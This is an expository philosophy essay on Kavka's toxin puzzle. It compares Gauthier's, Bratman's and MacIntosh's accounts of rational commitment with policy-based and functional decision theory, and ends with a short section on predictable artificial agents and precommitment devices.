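Gauthier begins with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's the week after. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once her crops are in, she will gain nothing by helping her neighbour. If she judges each act only by its consequences, she won't return his help. He can see this, so he doesn't help her. She could persuade him by sincerely assuring him that she will return his help, but she can't be sincere if she expects to have no good reason to do it.

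Gauthier thinks she is deliberating badly, rather than being rational but unlucky. Her aim is for her life to go as well as possible, and he argues that she should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect, including both the options it opens up and the acts it leads her to choose. If she deliberated in a way that led her to keep worthwhile commitments, she could give the assurance and get her crops in.

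This doesn't make every commitment worth keeping. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. She should break the promise if her friend would hardly mind. But suppose she offers a hundred dollars for something that is worth that much to her, and then learns that the seller would have taken fifty. Gauthier thinks she should still pay the hundred, because she is better off making the offer and honouring it than she would have been making no offer. Keeping the promise to her friend would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. So when the time comes to act, a person should follow through if doing so leaves her at least as well off as she could have expected to be had she never committed herself. Otherwise she should do whatever is now best.

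To apply this to the toxin, suppose that a day of illness is as bad as losing 10,000 dollars. The possible results are then:

- She commits herself and drinks: 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000.
- She makes no commitment: 0.
- She intends to drink, collects the money and doesn't drink: 1,000,000.

The last result is the best, but she can't plan it, since planning not to drink would rule out intending to drink. The best course she can choose is to commit herself and drink, which leaves her 990,000 dollars better off than if she had never committed herself. Gauthier concludes that she should drink the toxin, even though the money is already hers. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

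He supports this by imagining that she could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the payer, it would be worth a miserable night as well as a day's illness. Surely, then, it is rational for her simply to decide to drink and avoid the miserable night.

An opponent can accept the couch case and still reject Gauthier's conclusion. The agent on the couch has no choice to make in the morning, but an agent who has only made up her mind does, and she needs a reason to choose the toxin. Gauthier replies that, on his opponents' view, a rational person has to get around her own rationality to get the money. His account would avoid that, but it assumes that people should judge standards of rationality by how well they would do by following them, which his opponents can deny.

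Most threats fail the same test, because someone who carries out a threat that did not deter anyone ends up worse off than if she had never made it.

MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that even the commitments the test approves will not last, which he calls the reversion problem. He raises it about agreements to cooperate, but it applies equally to the toxin. Once the money is in the bank, the recipient can consider intending not to drink instead. She still wants what she wanted the night before, and not drinking would save her 10,000 dollars' worth of illness. The considerations that favoured the first intention now favour replacing it. Since she can foresee this at midnight, she can't commit herself to drinking.

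Gauthier once suggested to MacIntosh that a person whose commitments reverted like this would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know her commitments were empty. That is true, but it only explains why she would like her commitments to last, not how they could last while her aims stay the same. MacIntosh's own solution is for her to change her aims. In the farmers' case, for instance, she would come to care more about keeping her word than about her original goals.

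Neither solution would help her meet condition C, Mele's rule that the winner must be convinced there will be no reason to drink. If she came to care about drinking, she would have an ordinary reason to do it. If she accepts Gauthier's theory, she also has a reason, because drinking is part of the best course she could have chosen. At midnight, she can foresee either reason. So if Gauthier is right, ordinary people can win the prize Kavka's billionaire offers, but not under Mele's extra rule.

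### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman also thinks people should often stick to their plans, because they have limited time to deliberate and need to predict their own actions to coordinate with others. Starting from scratch at every step would defeat the purpose of planning. The difficulty is to explain why these reasons are grounds for resisting temptation but not for drinking the toxin.

In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) sets out two simpler views that Bratman wants to avoid. On the first, a person should act on how she ranks her options when the time comes, so she should give in whenever temptation changes her ranking. On the second, she should act on how she ranked them when she made her resolution, which makes her too much like a machine locked into its plan.

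Bratman's alternative keeps the linking principle and adds a no-regret condition for sticking to an intention. The condition is that an agent who sticks to the intention will be glad of it at the end of the plan, and one who abandons it will regret doing so.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, applies this idea to a person who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she will later regret it if she does, but not if she sticks to one. Her later attitude therefore supports the resolution. In the toxin case, her later attitude counts against drinking the toxin, because she will regret making herself ill for nothing. Since she can foresee at midnight that it would be rational to drop the intention, the linking principle implies that she can't rationally form it.

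Gauthier might answer that a woman who has a million dollars and has got over a day of sickness will be glad about the whole course of events. But Bratman is asking how she will feel about having decided to drink the toxin when she knew the money was already hers. Gauthier thinks she should evaluate the course of action that began with her commitment, while Bratman thinks she should evaluate the choice she still had in the afternoon.

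Bratman needs the appeal to later regret for a further reason. He thinks people who govern their own lives over time care about doing so, and that this concern can give them enough reason to keep a resolution at a party. It might then also give them enough reason to drink the toxin, which he thinks is the wrong result. He could say that avoiding illness always matters more, but he sees no principled way to defend treating the two cases differently. His solution is that a plan usually extends beyond the act to the time when the agent looks back on it.

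Holton questions the no-regret condition with a case about Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. Everyone involved can see that it would be rational for him to stick to one of them. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he won't regret abandoning a commitment, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad that he kept it. The condition fails in both cases, so it can't be a requirement for every commitment worth keeping. This doesn't show that drinking the toxin is rational, though, because the drinker would gain nothing by it, whereas Yuri would end a miserable situation by settling on one woman.

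### Ted and the linking principle

Whether Ted refutes the linking principle, as Rudy-Hiller suspects, depends on what "rational" means. If an act is rational only when there is some reason for it, Ted is a counterexample, since he knows he will have no reason to drink. He is not a counterexample if every act that is not irrational counts as rational, at least on Mele's ability-sensitive conception of reasons, under which Ted has no reason against drinking either.

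Bratman's wording favours the weaker reading. In the version Holton quotes, a person who rationally settles on an act will not suppose that she should later "rationally, abandon her intention" for an alternative. Ted doesn't suppose this, since he would be just as ill if he abandoned his intention. Bratman also wrote in 2017 that people who plan rationally suppose it will be "rationally permissible" to carry out their plans, which is less than supposing they will have positive reasons to do so.

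The version Holton quotes also applies only to people who expect to have rational control over whether they perform the act. Ted can control whether he drinks intentionally, but he will drink the toxin no matter what he decides, so the principle arguably doesn't apply to him. A counterexample would have to involve someone who could leave the toxin alone and still rationally intended to drink it.

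Ted also fails both parts of the no-regret condition. He won't be glad that he kept his intention, and he would have nothing to regret if he dropped it, because he would be ill either way. The condition therefore gives him no support for keeping the intention. But he doesn't need the support that a tempted person needs, since nothing draws him towards another course. This fits Mele's view that Ted is merely stuck with his intention.

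Gauthier's test gives a different result. If Ted makes no commitment, he will drink anyway and lose the equivalent of 10,000 dollars. If he commits himself and drinks, he comes out 990,000 dollars ahead. The commitment leaves him a million dollars better off, so by this test his drinking is rational and he has a reason for it. Mele's Ted is convinced that he has no such reason. Condition C concerns only what he is convinced of, so he could meet it even if Gauthier were right, but not if he believed Gauthier.

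Mele's 1996 paper on this disagreement is largely a critique of Gauthier and Edward McClennen, whom Rudy-Hiller names as the most prominent dissenters from the view that ordinary rational people can't form the intention. Mele's criticism concerns the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out. He would not treat this connection as automatic, because he reaches separate verdicts on Ted's intention and Ted's drinking.

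### Reading an intention and predicting an act

Some decision theorists compare policies instead of single acts. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, and they judge it by the overall results of having it. To compare policies for the toxin, suppose the scanner is fallible and its midnight reading matches what the recipient does the next day with probability *p*.

If her policy is to drink, she gets the million with probability *p* and is ill in any case. On average she gains 1,000,000*p* − 10,000. If her policy is not to drink, she is never ill but gets the million only when the reading is wrong, so on average she gains 1,000,000(1 − *p*). The policy of drinking pays better when:

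1,000,000*p* − 10,000 > 1,000,000(1 − *p*)

2,000,000*p* > 1,010,000

*p* > 0.505

The policy of drinking is worth more than the policy of not drinking as long as the reading is slightly better than a coin toss. At *p* = 0.8, the policy of drinking is worth 790,000 dollars and the policy of not drinking is worth 200,000.

In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) makes a similar calculation. In his example, the lie detector recognises 90% of true statements and catches 80% of lies, and the illness costs 100,000 dollars. Someone who intends to drink and admits it can expect 800,000 dollars, while someone who doesn't intend to drink can expect at most 200,000, by lying. Yet Wapner judges the better-paying option irrational and, like Kavka, thinks that a rational person can't honestly intend to drink. His figures establish which policy it would be better to have, but not that a rational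 person can adopt it.

Wapner also assumes that whoever intends to drink will go on to drink. Kavka's contract allows people to change their minds, so even a perfect detector of intentions could be a poor predictor of acts. Suppose a quarter of the people who intend at midnight to drink the toxin change their minds after breakfast. The billionaire still has to pay everyone who formed the intention, and those who change their minds keep the money without falling ill. If he instead based payment on a perfect prediction of whether each person would drink, he would pay only those who were going to drink.

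Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer to this second arrangement. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay a thousand dollars on arrival. The driver can't force her to pay but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value the loss from being left to die at a million dollars. If the driver is right 99% of the time about whether she would pay, a policy of paying costs her 10,990 dollars on average, with 990 in expected payments and 10,000 for the 1% chance of being left behind. A policy of refusing costs her 990,000 on average.

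Yudkowsky and Soares describe the driver as a lie detector and later as someone who predicts whether the traveller will pay. The difference matters if a traveller sincerely means to pay and then changes her mind in the city, because she would pass a lie detector but an accurate predictor would foresee that she won't pay. They rule this case out by assuming that the agents know what they would do on arrival. A traveller who knows that she would refuse can't honestly say that she would pay, just as the ordinary recipient of the billionaire's offer can't intend to drink the toxin if she knows she won't try to.

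Under both standard decision theories, the traveller should keep her money once she is safe. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best consequences, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn of having performed. Under the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, she should instead ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. An accurate prediction also depends on that output, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the works that explored similar ideas.

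Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument like Gauthier's couch argument. A follower of either standard theory would gladly make a precommitment, an arrangement that prevents or penalises a later change of plan. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Some causal decision theorists reply that it can be rational to bind oneself now to an act that would be irrational later. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to call a theory correct if it advises people to stop following it.

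Even if they are right about the hitchhiker, it doesn't follow that one should drink the toxin. A traveller facing a reliable predictor can't expect both to be rescued and to keep her money. But the recipient of the billionaire's offer may be able to leave the toxin alone even if the scanner read her intention correctly at midnight. The more often people change their minds after an accurate reading, the weaker the argument for a policy of drinking.

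A fallible scanner also creates a difficulty for Gauthier. If it fails to detect the recipient's intention, there will be no money in her account the next morning. Drinking would then leave her worse off than if she had never committed herself, so by his test she should not drink. She could sincerely intend to drink if she is paid, but perhaps not to drink whatever happens. Gauthier discusses the same problem for a farmer who might find, after promising to return her neighbour's help, that she would have been better off without it.

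His solution is to extend the test to policies. For example, a firm may rationally take a loss to retaliate against a competitor's price cuts if its policy of retaliating leaves it better off overall than having no such policy. The extended test again permits some threats, but not one so disastrous to carry out that it would outweigh the policy's benefits. Similarly, someone who received the billionaire's offer every month might rationally drink after an unlucky reading, but someone who received it only once would have no other winnings to make up for her illness.

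### Artificial agents

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with rational agents in general, but they note that one could program a decision rule into a machine. They also suggest that a predictor could simulate an agent on a computer. If the agent is deterministic and the simulation is perfect, both will always produce the same act. Someone who inspected such an agent's program could read its current intention and predict any change of mind. In the toxin case, *p* would be 1, and a policy of drinking would earn 990,000 dollars, while a policy of not drinking would earn nothing. This holds only if nobody alters the program after the inspection and the simulation receives the same information as the agent.

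People rarely have such detailed knowledge of each other. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decision-making to judging the agent by its reputation, which is usually the best people can do.

Fixing a machine's behaviour in advance is a form of precommitment. Wapner's example is the doomsday machine described by the physicist Herman Kahn, which retaliates automatically after a nuclear attack. An enemy who knows about the machine doesn't have to wonder whether anyone would go through with the retaliation, because it requires no human decision.
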